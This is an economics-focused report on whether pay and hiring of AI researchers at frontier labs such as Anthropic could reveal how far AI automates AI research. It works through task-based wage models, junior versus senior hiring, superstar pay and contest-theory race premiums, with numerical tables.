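# AI researcher hiring and pay as a signal of automated AI research

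## What pay and hiring at AI labs could reveal

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They now leave much of their own programming to these models. Anthropic's model, Claude, writes 90% of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). This French trade-press article reports on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

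Anthropic has grown even though a company in that position might be expected to need fewer people. It went from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts the cost at more than $100,000 per person per month. Meta reportedly offered top researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million in 2025, though a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received one, according to Ning's *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (2026).

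Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a business plan built around "closing the loop", meaning AI that develops its own successors. That plan makes it even more puzzling that the company competes so hard for human researchers. AI may do less of the research than the code figures imply, or it may do so much that the work still left to people has become more valuable.

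### What an AI researcher does

At most frontier labs, "researcher" covers two overlapping jobs. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes research scientists as coming up with hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting unexpected results and deciding which projects get computing power. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs and put together the data.

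Suppose a scientist suspects that a model would reason better if its training text contained more mathematics. To test this, someone has to build several versions of the data, write code to train a small model on each, start the runs on a cluster of chips, and restart them when they fail. Then someone has to compare the scores, judge whether the difference is real, and decide whether to try the idea on a much larger model, where a mistake costs far more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in the same order: coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results.

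These steps use very different amounts of research compute (computing power for experiments and training, as opposed to serving customers). A person needs almost none to think of the idea. Training the models takes a lot, and faster coding doesn't free up chips. Once an AI system takes over the thinking or the coding, those steps start to use compute too, because AI runs on chips. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that producing code and running an experiment now take almost no human time, though they still use compute. For now, people keep an advantage in research taste, the skill of judging which experiments are worth running.

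New staff at Anthropic typically carry out tasks that someone else has specified. With experience, they get a goal and find their own method, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Favaro and Clark report that Claude already matches or beats skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them in choosing goals. If that is right, AI will automate junior work before senior work.

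The research group Epoch AI tried to break the work down further in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks, from spotting problems in a training run to deciding whether to scale up a training recipe. Its researchers scored each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the job with little or no human involvement, though they call the scores quite subjective. The list is still a useful corrective to any single percentage, because writing code is only part of the work it covers.

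### Automation, takeoff and two words from economics

AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research and development tasks that people used to do, from writing code to choosing experiments. The automation can be slight, as when a lab asks a model to suggest hypotheses, or complete, which Chan and colleagues describe as teams of artificial researchers carrying out the whole process.

Takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does much of the work of improving AI. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that an "intelligence explosion" would follow the first machine smarter than people. But a lab could automate a lot of research without causing a takeoff. Toner and colleagues report on a closed workshop in July 2025 at which people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society disagreed about whether automation would lead to one. Some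 expected each improvement to speed up the next. Others thought progress would slow to the pace of the work AI still couldn't do, or that researchers would keep discovering new kinds of work that only people could handle. They broadly agreed that an explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but disagreed about nearly everything else, including how likely it was.

Automation affects people differently depending on whether AI is a complement to them or a substitute. Two inputs are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if more of one makes the other less needed. A coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs code by itself, is a substitute for someone whose job was to turn another person's specification into code. The same agent is a complement to someone who decides which of fifty possible experiments to run, because each good decision now leads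 to a result much sooner. This could change over time, since an agent that learned to pick experiments well would start to substitute for that person too.

There is some evidence that AI can complement human workers. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. These findings call for some caution because the company was studying itself with its own data. Still, it is plausible that people who can tell good output from bad become harder to do without when output is easy to produce.

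### Reading a price and a quantity together

Pay and headcount are each easy to misread alone. Pay can rise because labs want more researchers than before, or because suitable people have become scarcer while labs want no more than before. An enormous pay offer is consistent with either explanation. Headcount helps distinguish them, because it tends to rise along with pay in the first case but doesn't rise in the second.

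Total spending on staff is even harder to interpret because it is headcount multiplied by average pay. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's personnel expenses rose 486% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and that most of the increase was stock-based compensation. This is pay in shares or options, which companies record at their estimated value when they grant them. If a company's valuation rises, a new employee who gets the same number of shares as last year's recruit is recorded as better paid.

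Four combinations of pay and hiring matter most here.

| What outsiders would see | What it would suggest at first sight |
|---|---|
| Pay and headcount both rise | AI makes researchers more productive, so labs want more of them |
| Pay rises while hiring stops | Labs are holding on to people whose judgement AI can't yet match, and need no others |
| Pay and headcount both fall | AI has replaced researchers |
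| Pay rises at the top while junior hiring falls | AI does the execution and makes good judgement more valuable |

At the company level, pay and hiring both appear to be rising at Anthropic, but an ordinary commercial boom produces the same pattern. Anthropic's revenue grew from about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and a company growing that fast hires salespeople, lawyers and support staff regardless of what is happening in its research teams. Chan and colleagues would exclude such staff from any count of researchers for this reason.

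Growth in the research teams themselves would also be ambiguous. Chan and colleagues argue that human labour should become more valuable shortly before full automation, so headcount could stay high or even rise as long as one necessary task, such as setting the direction of research, still needs people. Automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measures that outsiders watch. Rising pay and headcount are therefore compatible with both very little automation and nearly complete automation, which limits their value as a warning sign.

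Rising pay and frozen hiring together could mean that a takeoff is near, or just that researchers are scarce. A headhunter quoted in Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on the competition for AI staff, estimated that only about 200 people in China could lead the large-scale training of a new model. If that is roughly right, extra money mostly moves those people between employers. Pay rises and total headcount hardly changes, even if AI has replaced no one.

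If pay and headcount both fell, AI might have taken the jobs, or money might have run short. Ning argues that extreme pay goes to whichever position is the current bottleneck, and lasts only while buyers have the cash and the bottleneck stays where it is. Chan and colleagues point out that funding cycles and changes of strategy also affect headcount. Toner and colleagues warn that if AI took over research quickly, labs might sideline their human staff before changing whom they hired or fired. A lab could keep paying several hundred researchers who no longer contributed much, so a steady headcount would not rule out that AI had taken over the research.

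The most direct evidence concerns the split between senior and junior staff. At Anthropic, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, even as technical jobs grew overall, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an account of the study by Wilmers and colleagues. About a third of the company's machine-learning managers said in an April 2026 survey that they had hired fewer people because of AI. This is close to the sign Toner and colleagues suggested watching for, which is a lab that drops entry-level research engineers in favour of research scientists.

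It is one company, though, and managers at a firm that sells AI may be quick to credit AI for their decisions. Chinese labs seem to be moving the other way. Wallstreetcn reported that doctoral interns in core AI teams at the largest technology companies there can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, compared with an average of about 10,000 yuan a month two years earlier. Whatever effect AI is having on junior work in general, those companies are still bidding for beginners they think will be exceptional.

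### Why outsiders would want such a signal

Outsiders have almost no regular access to the most informative facts about the labs, which would be simpler to use than pay and hiring: how much of the research AI does, how often people overrule the AI and how fast the work is going. Toner and colleagues say public knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". They also take seriously the possibility that research could speed up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems started operating in the outside world.

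Labs have reasons to keep this information private. Rivals could learn a good deal about a lab's resources and productivity from figures on how it uses its compute, and in 2024 many frontier labs stopped disclosing the compute used for their main training runs. Chan and colleagues add that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. A lab that sells coding agents, however, has an incentive to overstate how much code AI writes.

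Epoch AI explains that forecasters have had to rely on proxies. They extend trends in compute, or in the length of tasks that AI can finish without help, and then guess at what point in the trend AI could do a researcher's job. As a result, they track whatever is easiest to measure. Retraining a small, old model is a convenient test, but it is very unlike coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code, with no clear standard of success.

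Pay and hiring are indirect evidence as well, but they leave a public record that a lab can't easily hide. Employees list their jobs on LinkedIn, companies advertise vacancies, and publicly traded firms have to publish accounts. Chan and colleagues list researcher headcount among the measures that third parties can more easily estimate from public sources. Salaries are more sensitive, and leaked figures probably overrepresent unusually high pay.

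Hiring also commits a lab's money, whereas an executive can predict an automated researcher by 2028 without spending anything. A lab that recruits several hundred people on packages that take years to pay out is betting that they will still be useful for some of that time, and a hiring freeze is the opposite bet. Chan and colleagues concede that most measures of automation record what has already happened. Hiring decisions may reveal a little about what the labs expect to happen next, provided that outsiders can separate this from everything else that affects pay and headcount.

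The main questions are whether the start of a takeoff would raise pay for human AI researchers, stop labs from hiring them, or do one and then the other, and whether anyone outside the labs could recognise it in time.

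## How automation can first raise and then lower researchers' pay

Economists who study automation usually divide a job into tasks and ask which ones a machine can do. In one common type of model, pay first rises as machines take over more tasks, sometimes enormously, and collapses only when very little is left that only people can do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, used such a model to study wages across a whole economy on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) is about the speed of AI research rather than salaries, but its equation for output has the same form, so the result about wages carries over.

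### Research as a collection of tasks

Suppose AI research consists of many tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. L is the amount of human labour and Z is the amount of AI labour, measured in units such that one unit of either does the same amount of work on a task that both can do. If L is 1 and Z is 100, a lab's AI systems can supply 100 times as much work as its researchers.

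As long as people are the scarcer input, the lab puts all of them on the tasks AI can't do and spreads its AI labour over everything else. Its total research output, R, is then:

R = [α^(1/σ) Z^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If AI labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to human labour, the lab raises its ratio of AI to human labour by about σ%. At σ = 0, research needs inputs in fixed proportions, so more of one is useless without more of the other. At very high values, the lab can make up for a neglected task by doing more of another.

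Korinek and Suh generally assume that σ is below 1, which makes the tasks complements. That seems reasonable for research, since excellent code can't make up for a badly chosen experiment. Tadepalli uses 0.61, taken from a model of the wider economy, and allows for values from 0 to 0.83.

If labs compete for staff, a researcher earns roughly what one more researcher would add to output. For the equation above, that is:

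wage = ((1−α)R/L)^(1/σ)

Both formulas stop applying once α reaches Z/(L+Z). By then AI labour is spread over so many tasks that people add as much output on the automated tasks as on the remaining ones. Output is then L + Z, and a person earns the same as a unit of AI labour.

### A worked example

With σ = 0.5, L = 1 and Z = 100, the formulas become R = 1/(α²/100 + (1−α)²) and a wage of ((1−α)R)². When AI can do 90% of the tasks (α = 0.9), the two terms in the denominator are 0.0081 and 0.01, so R is 1/0.0181, or about 55. The wage is then (0.1 × 55)², or about 30.

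| Share of tasks AI can do | Research output | Researcher's wage | Earnings of one unit of AI labour | Researchers' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | none | 100% |
| 50% | 4.0 | 3.9 | under 0.001 | 99% |
| 80% | 21.6 | 18.6 | 0.03 | 86% |
| 90% | 55.2 | 30.5 | 0.25 | 55% |
| 95% | 86.8 | 18.8 | 0.68 | 22% |
| 99% and above | 101 | about 1 | about 1 | 1% |

The wage peaks when AI can do almost exactly 90% of the tasks. Until then, automation raises pay because people can concentrate on fewer tasks, each of which limits what a large amount of AI work can produce. With half the tasks automated, each human task gets 2 units of labour and each automated task gets 200, so a little more human work is worth a lot. At 90% the figures are 10 and 111. At 99% the two are about equal, so human work is no longer scarce relative to AI work and the wage has fallen.

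Pay alone can't show which side of the peak a lab is on. A researcher earns about 19 both when AI does 80% of the tasks and when it does 95%. But the researchers' share of the total value keeps falling as AI does more of the tasks, from 86% at the first point to 22% at the second. An outsider would therefore learn more from seeing how a lab divides its research spending between people and AI than from seeing only salaries.

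The rise and fall in pay could also be quick. Tadepalli starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. At that rate, a lab that had automated half its research would reach 92% in about nine months and more than 99% in under two years. In the example, the wage would rise from 3.9 to about 29 and fall back to 1 in that time. The calculation is very rough because it assumes that METR's tidy, self-contained tasks are representative of research and that the quantity of AI labour stays fixed. But if a pay boom did last less than two years, many of the pay packages it produced would run for longer than the boom.

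### What the peak depends on

If tasks are easier to substitute for one another, the wage peak is lower and comes earlier. With σ = 2 and everything else unchanged, the wage peaks at about 5.5, when AI can do 45% of the tasks, and falls to 3.1 by the time AI can do 90%. With σ = 10, the peak is about 1.5. If the tasks were perfect substitutes, the wage would stay at 1 throughout, because a unit of AI work would always be as useful as a unit of researchers' work.

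The amount of AI labour matters at least as much. With 10 units instead of 100, and σ back at 0.5, the wage peaks at about 4.7 when AI can do 70% of the tasks. With 10,000 units, it peaks at about 2,550 when AI can do 99% of them. These figures are not salary forecasts, but they show that two kinds of AI progress affect researchers' pay differently. Tadepalli calls them efficiency, meaning more output from the same chips on tasks AI can already do, and capability, meaning a larger share of tasks that AI can do. Greater efficiency always raises researchers' pay until human labour stops being scarce. Greater capability raises it at first and then lowers it.

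The example also fixes the number of researchers, the value of each unit of research, and the set of tasks. If a hundred times as much research were worth less than a hundred times as much, the whole curve would be lower. Korinek and Suh defend the fixed set of tasks by defining tasks so narrowly that a new job is just a new combination of existing tasks. AI could instead create work that didn't exist before. Chan and colleagues suggest that people may move towards checking whether AI has designed and run experiments correctly, which would slow the growth of α.

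Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that every researcher can do every remaining task. Korinek and Suh drop it in an extension where workers differ in the hardest task they can do. Those whose limit AI has passed compete directly with machines, while the rest share the remaining human work. If AI has passed the limits of half the researchers in the example by the time it can do 90% of the tasks, the upper half earn about 51 each, compared with 30 if everyone could do the remaining work. The lower half earn about 0.1, a tenth of what they made before automation began. Average pay would still be much higher than before automation, which could be mistaken for a boom for researchers in general.

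### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh prove that wages rise and then fall as automation advances whenever σ is below 1 and the stocks of labour and capital (machines, buildings and chips) are fixed. Automation raises wages by using plentiful capital for more tasks, and lowers them by confining workers to fewer tasks. The first effect is larger at the start, but the second always becomes larger eventually. The fall can be much steeper than the rise. With ten times as much capital as labour and σ = 0.2, wages rise until machines can do slightly more than 80% of the tasks, then fall about 85% by the time machines can do 91%.

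Capital doesn't stay fixed, of course, and more of it pushes wages back up. The outcome therefore depends on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions with σ = 0.5, starting from an economy where machines already do about 61% of tasks:

| Scenario | What happens to automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They keep rising, and output grows about 2% a year |
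| Baseline AGI | Complete after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A rapid burst, then a long tail of hard tasks | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the last scenario, wages collapse much as they do in the aggressive AGI scenario, although machines never become able to do every task. After the burst of automation, investment catches up, labour becomes scarce again, and pay recovers. A crash in researchers' pay would therefore be weak evidence that AI could do the whole job.

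Korinek and Suh also consider the case where AI automates research, and find that wages can then rise without limit because better technology makes everyone more productive. But this result applies to the people who make goods, whom the model keeps in a separate pool from researchers, so it doesn't show that researchers' pay would rise.

Other assumptions lead to a milder outcome for wages. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), machines learn from the data that production generates. The economy can still end up fully automated, but the last part takes a very long time, and wages stagnate in the long run even as growth explodes. If AI research worked the same way, and the last few skills were hard for machines to learn because little data existed on them, researchers' pay might level off instead of crashing.

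### When the last human step decides the quality

The task model treats research as a quantity, but whether a project is good or useless depends largely on quality, and a mistake at any stage can ruin the rest. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, models such jobs by multiplying the quality of the tasks together. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, so when a machine takes one over, the worker has more time for the others.

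A small example shows how strong this effect can be. A researcher has 40 hours a week for four steps: choosing an idea, designing the experiment, running it and analysing the results. Each ten hours spent on a step adds 1 to its quality, and output is the product of the four qualities. Splitting the week evenly produces 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If AI takes over the last two steps at a quality of 1, the researcher can spend twenty hours on each of the others, and output rises to 2 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 4. If the AI did its steps only half as well as the researcher used to, output would be 2 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the same as before.

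If AI does everything except choose the idea, the researcher spends all 40 hours on that step and achieves a quality of 4. Ignoring the cost of running the AI, the gain from keeping the researcher is the extra output compared with letting AI choose the idea too. This assumes AI would choose ideas at the same quality as it does everything else. If that quality is 1, keeping the researcher raises output from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. If it is 2, output rises from 16 to 32, a gain of 16. At 3, the gain is 27. At 4, the gain is zero, because AI chooses ideas as well as a researcher who does nothing else. The researcher therefore benefits from better AI almost until AI makes the researcher unnecessary.

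Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures which simply add up the tasks exposed to AI will overstate how many people it displaces. The same objection applies to the share of code that AI writes. They also find that companies may automate in jumps, because automating one task changes how worthwhile it is to automate the next. Pay might then move in jumps too.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a plainer account of the same work, Gans cautions that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once complete automation is a credible threat, because the employer has an alternative even while the worker's contribution is still growing. The newsletter writer aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives a related reason to expect high pay to end abruptly. If automating a task costs $10 million, a company gains far more by automating the last human task in a job than by automating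 one of twenty, because it can save the whole salary only when no human tasks remain. High pay for the few skills that AI lacks makes those skills the most profitable to automate.

### From higher demand to higher pay or more hiring

In the task model, nobody new can enter the profession, so extra demand for researchers only raises their pay. In practice, it raises both pay and headcount, by amounts that depend on how many qualified people a raise attracts. Suppose labs want 50% more researchers at current salaries, and each 1% rise in pay reduces the number they want by about 1%. If a 1% rise in pay attracts only 0.1% more qualified people, pay goes up by about 45% and headcount by about 4%. If the same rise attracts 4% more, pay goes up by about 8% and headcount by about 38%.

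Senior researchers are probably close to the first case, because few people can lead a large training run and learning to do so takes years. Juniors are closer to the second, because universities turn out many capable graduates who could start within months. The same increase in demand would therefore raise pay for seniors but increase hiring of juniors. Likewise, if demand fell, junior salaries could hold steady while junior hiring collapsed.

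Demand for researchers also depends on how much more research the labs want when each researcher gets more done. aleximas gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten a day and customers still want only ten in total, nine workers lose their jobs. But if lower prices bring in enough new customers, the company hires more workers. Labs racing one another probably want much more research as it gets cheaper, as long as they have the chips to do it.

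Pay and headcount may move in opposite directions. Gans describes work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on whether automation removes the more or the less expert part of a job. If it removes the less expert part, fewer people have the skill to do the remaining work, so wages can rise as employment falls. Employment can rise and wages fall if it removes the expert part, because more people then qualify. AI that writes code but can't judge which experiments to run would push research towards higher pay and fewer jobs. AI with excellent research taste that still needed someone to supervise its runs would push it towards lower pay and more jobs.

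### Why labs might stop hiring juniors first

Hiring a junior researcher is an investment. Suppose a new recruit costs a lab $400,000 more than they contribute in the first year, counting salary and the time of the senior colleagues who check their work. In each of the next three years, they contribute $200,000 more than they cost, so the lab comes out $200,000 ahead over four years. If the lab expects AI to take over the work after two years, it should expect to lose $200,000 and shouldn't hire.

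Uncertainty gives the lab a reason to wait. If the two outcomes are equally likely, hiring now gains the lab nothing on average. If it waits until it knows how good the next models are, it can choose to hire only if the recruit would bring a net gain. Waiting is worth $100,000 on average, minus whatever the lab loses by managing without a junior in the meantime. So a lab could stop hiring juniors well before AI could replace them, even if it put the chance of replacement at no more than 50%.

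The same reasoning hardly applies to senior researchers, who contribute more than they cost almost from the start. Labs often pay them in shares that become theirs over several years. A researcher who adds $10 million a year is worth a four-year grant of $12 million even if the lab expects to need them for only two years. The junior in the example would never contribute enough to cover a grant that ran longer than the work. This difference between seniors and juniors is smaller if the lab can dismiss people and cancel the unpaid part of their grants. Waiting is also riskier with seniors, because a rival may hire them first.

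Employers outside the AI labs seem to make this distinction. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German companies in manufacturing and the information economy. The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for entry-level staff than for experienced staff. The researchers had wrongly predicted that managers would expect to increase their hiring of experienced staff.

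They also ran an experiment that had managers imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. Some managers read that the work was standardised, others that it needed judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of an entry-level recruit. This suggests juniors are vulnerable mainly because of the tasks they get. The managers were only stating their intentions, and their companies had a median of 38 employees, so the results are only loosely informative about frontier labs.

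Companies that expect automation don't always invest less in people. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) reports an experiment in which employers who received information about automation became more likely to plan further training for their staff. A company could train its current employees to work with AI and still hire fewer beginners, but the result shows that companies can respond to the same forecast in more than one way.

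The threat of automation can hold down pay too. Leduc and Liu (2019), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, model companies that can fill a vacancy or automate it if the cost turns out to be low enough. Having that option strengthens employers' bargaining position, so wages are lower even when companies automate few vacancies. A lab developing a promising automated researcher might therefore offer less to people whose work the system could soon do. That would widen the pay gap between junior researchers and the few senior ones the lab couldn't do without.

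A lab that stops training junior researchers will eventually run short of senior ones. Rost and Stephany raise this problem for companies in general, but it matters much less to a lab that expects AI to do the senior work by then. A long freeze on junior hiring, with no attempt to secure experienced staff for later, would suggest that the lab is unusually confident in automation.

### If chips are scarcer than people

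All of this assumes that a shortage of human work holds research back, but a lab may instead have more good ideas than chips to test them on. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out compute for experiments, possibly one of the biggest bottlenecks. It includes only the compute used to run the AI researchers.

In Korinek and Suh's model, a fixed input of this kind makes wages start to fall at a lower level of automation. They have in mind minerals and energy rather than chips, since factories can always make more chips, but a lab's stock of chips is also nearly fixed over a year or so. If the fixed input has a 10% share of output, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, where some tasks always remain for people.

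If the worked example gives half the weight to chips for experiments and half to thinking and coding, the wage peaks when AI can do 86% of the tasks, at about 4.4 times its starting level instead of 30 times. It ends at about a tenth of the starting level instead of returning to it, because a large amount of AI labour is competing to use the same chips. Lower pay at the top would then be a sign of scarce compute and a poor measure of how much of the research AI was doing.

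A shortage of chips could also change the order, so that pay at a lab might fall before it rises. In another extension, Korinek and Suh suppose that AI suddenly becomes able to do a large set of tasks before anyone has built the compute to run it. People keep doing those tasks at first. Their wages fall as the chips arrive and displace them, then rise again once they have all moved to other work.

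Scarce compute does give people's wages some protection. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers an economy where AI can do all work, given enough compute. People still earn wages, up to the value of the compute needed to reproduce their work, because employing them frees that compute for other uses. If reproducing an hour of a researcher's work takes $500 of compute, a lab gains by employing the researcher at any wage below $500 an hour. As compute becomes abundant, however, labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

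When a lab uses chips to run AI researchers, it gives up the experiments it could have run on them. In the version of the example where the number of chips for experiments is fixed, cutting the supply of AI labour from 100 units to 10 lowers the peak wage from 4.4 to about 1.8 times the starting wage, but raises the wage after full automation from 10% to 30% of the starting wage.

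## Why a race between labs raises the price of a few people

In the task model, every researcher who can do the remaining work earns the same wage, but real pay is far more unequal. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts annual pay at around $50,000 for a typical postdoc, roughly $1 million for most researchers at frontier labs, and more than $30 million for the stars. The figure for stars comes from news reports and the one for postdocs from survey data, so the ratio of about 600 to 1 is rough. Even within a frontier lab, the stars earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues.

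### Small differences in ability, large differences in pay

In 1981, the economist Sherwin Rosen described a "superstar effect", in which small differences in ability can produce large differences in pay when the best person's work reaches a very large market. A film actor can reach such a market because any number of people can watch the same film, whereas a plumber can fix only one sink at a time. Epoch AI found that actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers.

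Rosen's other condition is that quantity can't easily replace quality. As the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* explains, several mediocre singers are a poor substitute for one outstanding singer. Perri (2014) argues in *Substitution and superstars* that Rosen's model doesn't strictly need this condition, because more talented people also produce more. The condition still matters for AI labs, because if two good researchers could do a star's work, a lab could hire both for a couple of million dollars instead.

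Suppose a model earns $20 billion a year. One researcher's ideas would raise that by 1.1%, and the next best candidate's by 1%. The first researcher is only 10% better, but is worth $20 million a year more to the lab.

Epoch AI argues that AI research meets both conditions. Almost a billion people use ChatGPT through a handful of models, so one good idea can reach all of them. Labs are also short of compute, which limits how many ideas they can test. In Epoch AI's example, a lab can run ten large experiments at once. A star researcher gets useful insights from three of them, while a very good researcher gets useful insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they arrive at the same two insights.

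The example also suggests that a second star would add little if both found the same three insights. Epoch AI accepts that the effect depends on how many people have the same ability. A lab has reason to pay for several stars only if they have different ideas or work on different problems.

Epoch AI warns that a hundredfold gap in pay need not mean a hundredfold gap in ability. Top researchers may also earn more because they manage teams or know a rival's trade secrets. An AI system that reproduced a top researcher might therefore not speed up research much more than one that reproduced an average researcher. But the gap in ability could still be large. If research output is the product of five skills, someone 50% better at each is 7.6 times as productive. There is no good measure of researcher quality to settle the question.

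### What a better chance of winning is worth

A lab with no competitors could keep most of the value a star creates. Rivals force it to share that value, and they also give it another reason to pay. The race premium is the extra pay a lab offers because a hire improves its chance of beating rivals to a valuable lead:

race premium = change in the chance of winning × prize

If the prize is $1 trillion, a hire who raises the lab's chance of winning it by 0.01 percentage points is worth $100 million. That is as much as the largest signing bonuses Meta reportedly offered in 2025.

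The prize is the difference between what a lab would have if it won and if it lost. If those amounts are $1 trillion and $800 billion, the prize is only $200 billion, and the same hire is worth $20 million. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which models a race between countries, treats the size of the winner's advantage as a separate quantity for this reason.

A simple formula for the chance of winning comes from contest theory, which economists have applied to lobbying, lawsuits, sport and patent races. Suppose two labs have research strengths A and B. The first lab's chance of winning is:

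p = A/(A + B)

If both strengths are 1,000, each lab has a 50% chance of winning. Someone who adds 0.4 to the first lab's strength raises its chance to 50.01%, which is worth $100 million. But if that person would otherwise join the rival, the first lab's chance without them is 49.99%. Hiring them is then worth 0.02 percentage points, or $200 million, half of which comes from keeping their work from the rival.

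Dakhlia and Pecorino (2004), in *Rent-Seeking with Scarce Talent*, call hiring people to keep them from rivals "preemptive hiring". They mention a company that paid a takeover law firm an annual retainer, even though the firm did little or no work for it in most years. One stated reason was to keep the lawyers from working for rivals. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, study auctions in which a sale affects how the bidders interact afterwards, and find that the seller can collect money even from bidders who don't get the item. A star researcher who could help either of two competing labs has similar bargaining power.

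The premium doubles only when there are two labs. With three equal labs, keeping the person from one rival raises it by half, because the third lab also benefits from that rival's loss. With five labs, it rises by a quarter. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023), in *Startup Acquisitions*, likewise find that companies are most likely to hoard talent when they have few competitors. They model acqui-hires, in which a company buys a start-up mainly for its staff. A company may buy a team that would be more productive elsewhere, only because a rival might otherwise find it first.

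The contest formula gives pay that is far too high if every researcher is equally scarce. Dakhlia and Pecorino show that when two contestants value the prize equally and talent is scarce, competition raises wages until they add up to the whole prize. With a $1 trillion prize and 2,000 equally able researchers, each would earn $500 million, but most frontier-lab researchers earn around $1 million.

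Part of the explanation may be that labs can find more people of ordinary ability. In the same model, pay falls to what people could earn elsewhere once there is at least 50% more talent than the contestants would hire at that wage. The labs may also expect a much smaller prize, or researchers may have much less influence over who wins. The $100 million example shows how a tiny advantage could justify enormous pay, but it doesn't show that a particular person provides it.

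### Whether the premium grows as a lead becomes decisive

If a lead is decisive, so that the winner takes nearly everything, the prize is larger and the premium rises in proportion. If the runner-up's $800 billion fell to zero, the hire worth $20 million would again be worth $100 million.

A contest can also be decisive in the sense that a small advantage in research nearly guarantees victory. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, describe a version of the formula that allows for this:

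p = A^μ/(A^μ + B^μ)

At μ = 0, the winner is random, regardless of the labs' strength. As μ rises, the stronger lab becomes more likely to win, and at very high values it wins almost every time. A hire who raises a lab's strength by a small percentage raises its chance of winning, p, by about μ × p × (1 − p) times that percentage. The table applies this to someone who adds 0.04% to a lab's strength when the prize is $1 trillion and the person would otherwise work for neither lab.

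| Decisiveness (μ) | Labs are level | Hiring lab is 10% stronger | Hiring lab is twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $100 million | $89 million |
| 2 | $200 million | $198 million | $128 million |
| 5 | $500 million | $473 million | $59 million |
| 10 | $1,000 million | $803 million | $4 million |

Greater decisiveness always raises the premium when the labs are equally strong. If one lab is twice as strong as the other, the premium rises at first but nearly disappears as decisiveness increases further, because one more researcher can then hardly change who wins.

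This calculation holds the labs' strengths fixed, but the pattern is similar when contestants choose how hard to compete. *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (Sahm, 2022) shows that total effort first rises and then falls as a contest becomes more decisive. The more unequal the contestants, the sooner the fall begins. By Sahm's formulas, effort peaks at a μ of about 1.4 if the weaker contestant values the prize half as much as the stronger one, and at about 0.7 if it values the prize a tenth as much.

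Patent-race theory also predicts more effort in closer races. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found that both firms intensify their research if the follower catches up.

The experimental evidence is weaker. In a laboratory test of Harris and Vickers's model, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, leaders didn't invest more than followers who were close behind, and the size of the gap mostly didn't affect investment in the way the model predicted. Tied competitors did invest more near the end, but that may have been because people generally invested more as they progressed. If labs behave like those participants, spending on talent could climb towards the end of a race even when it isn't especially close.

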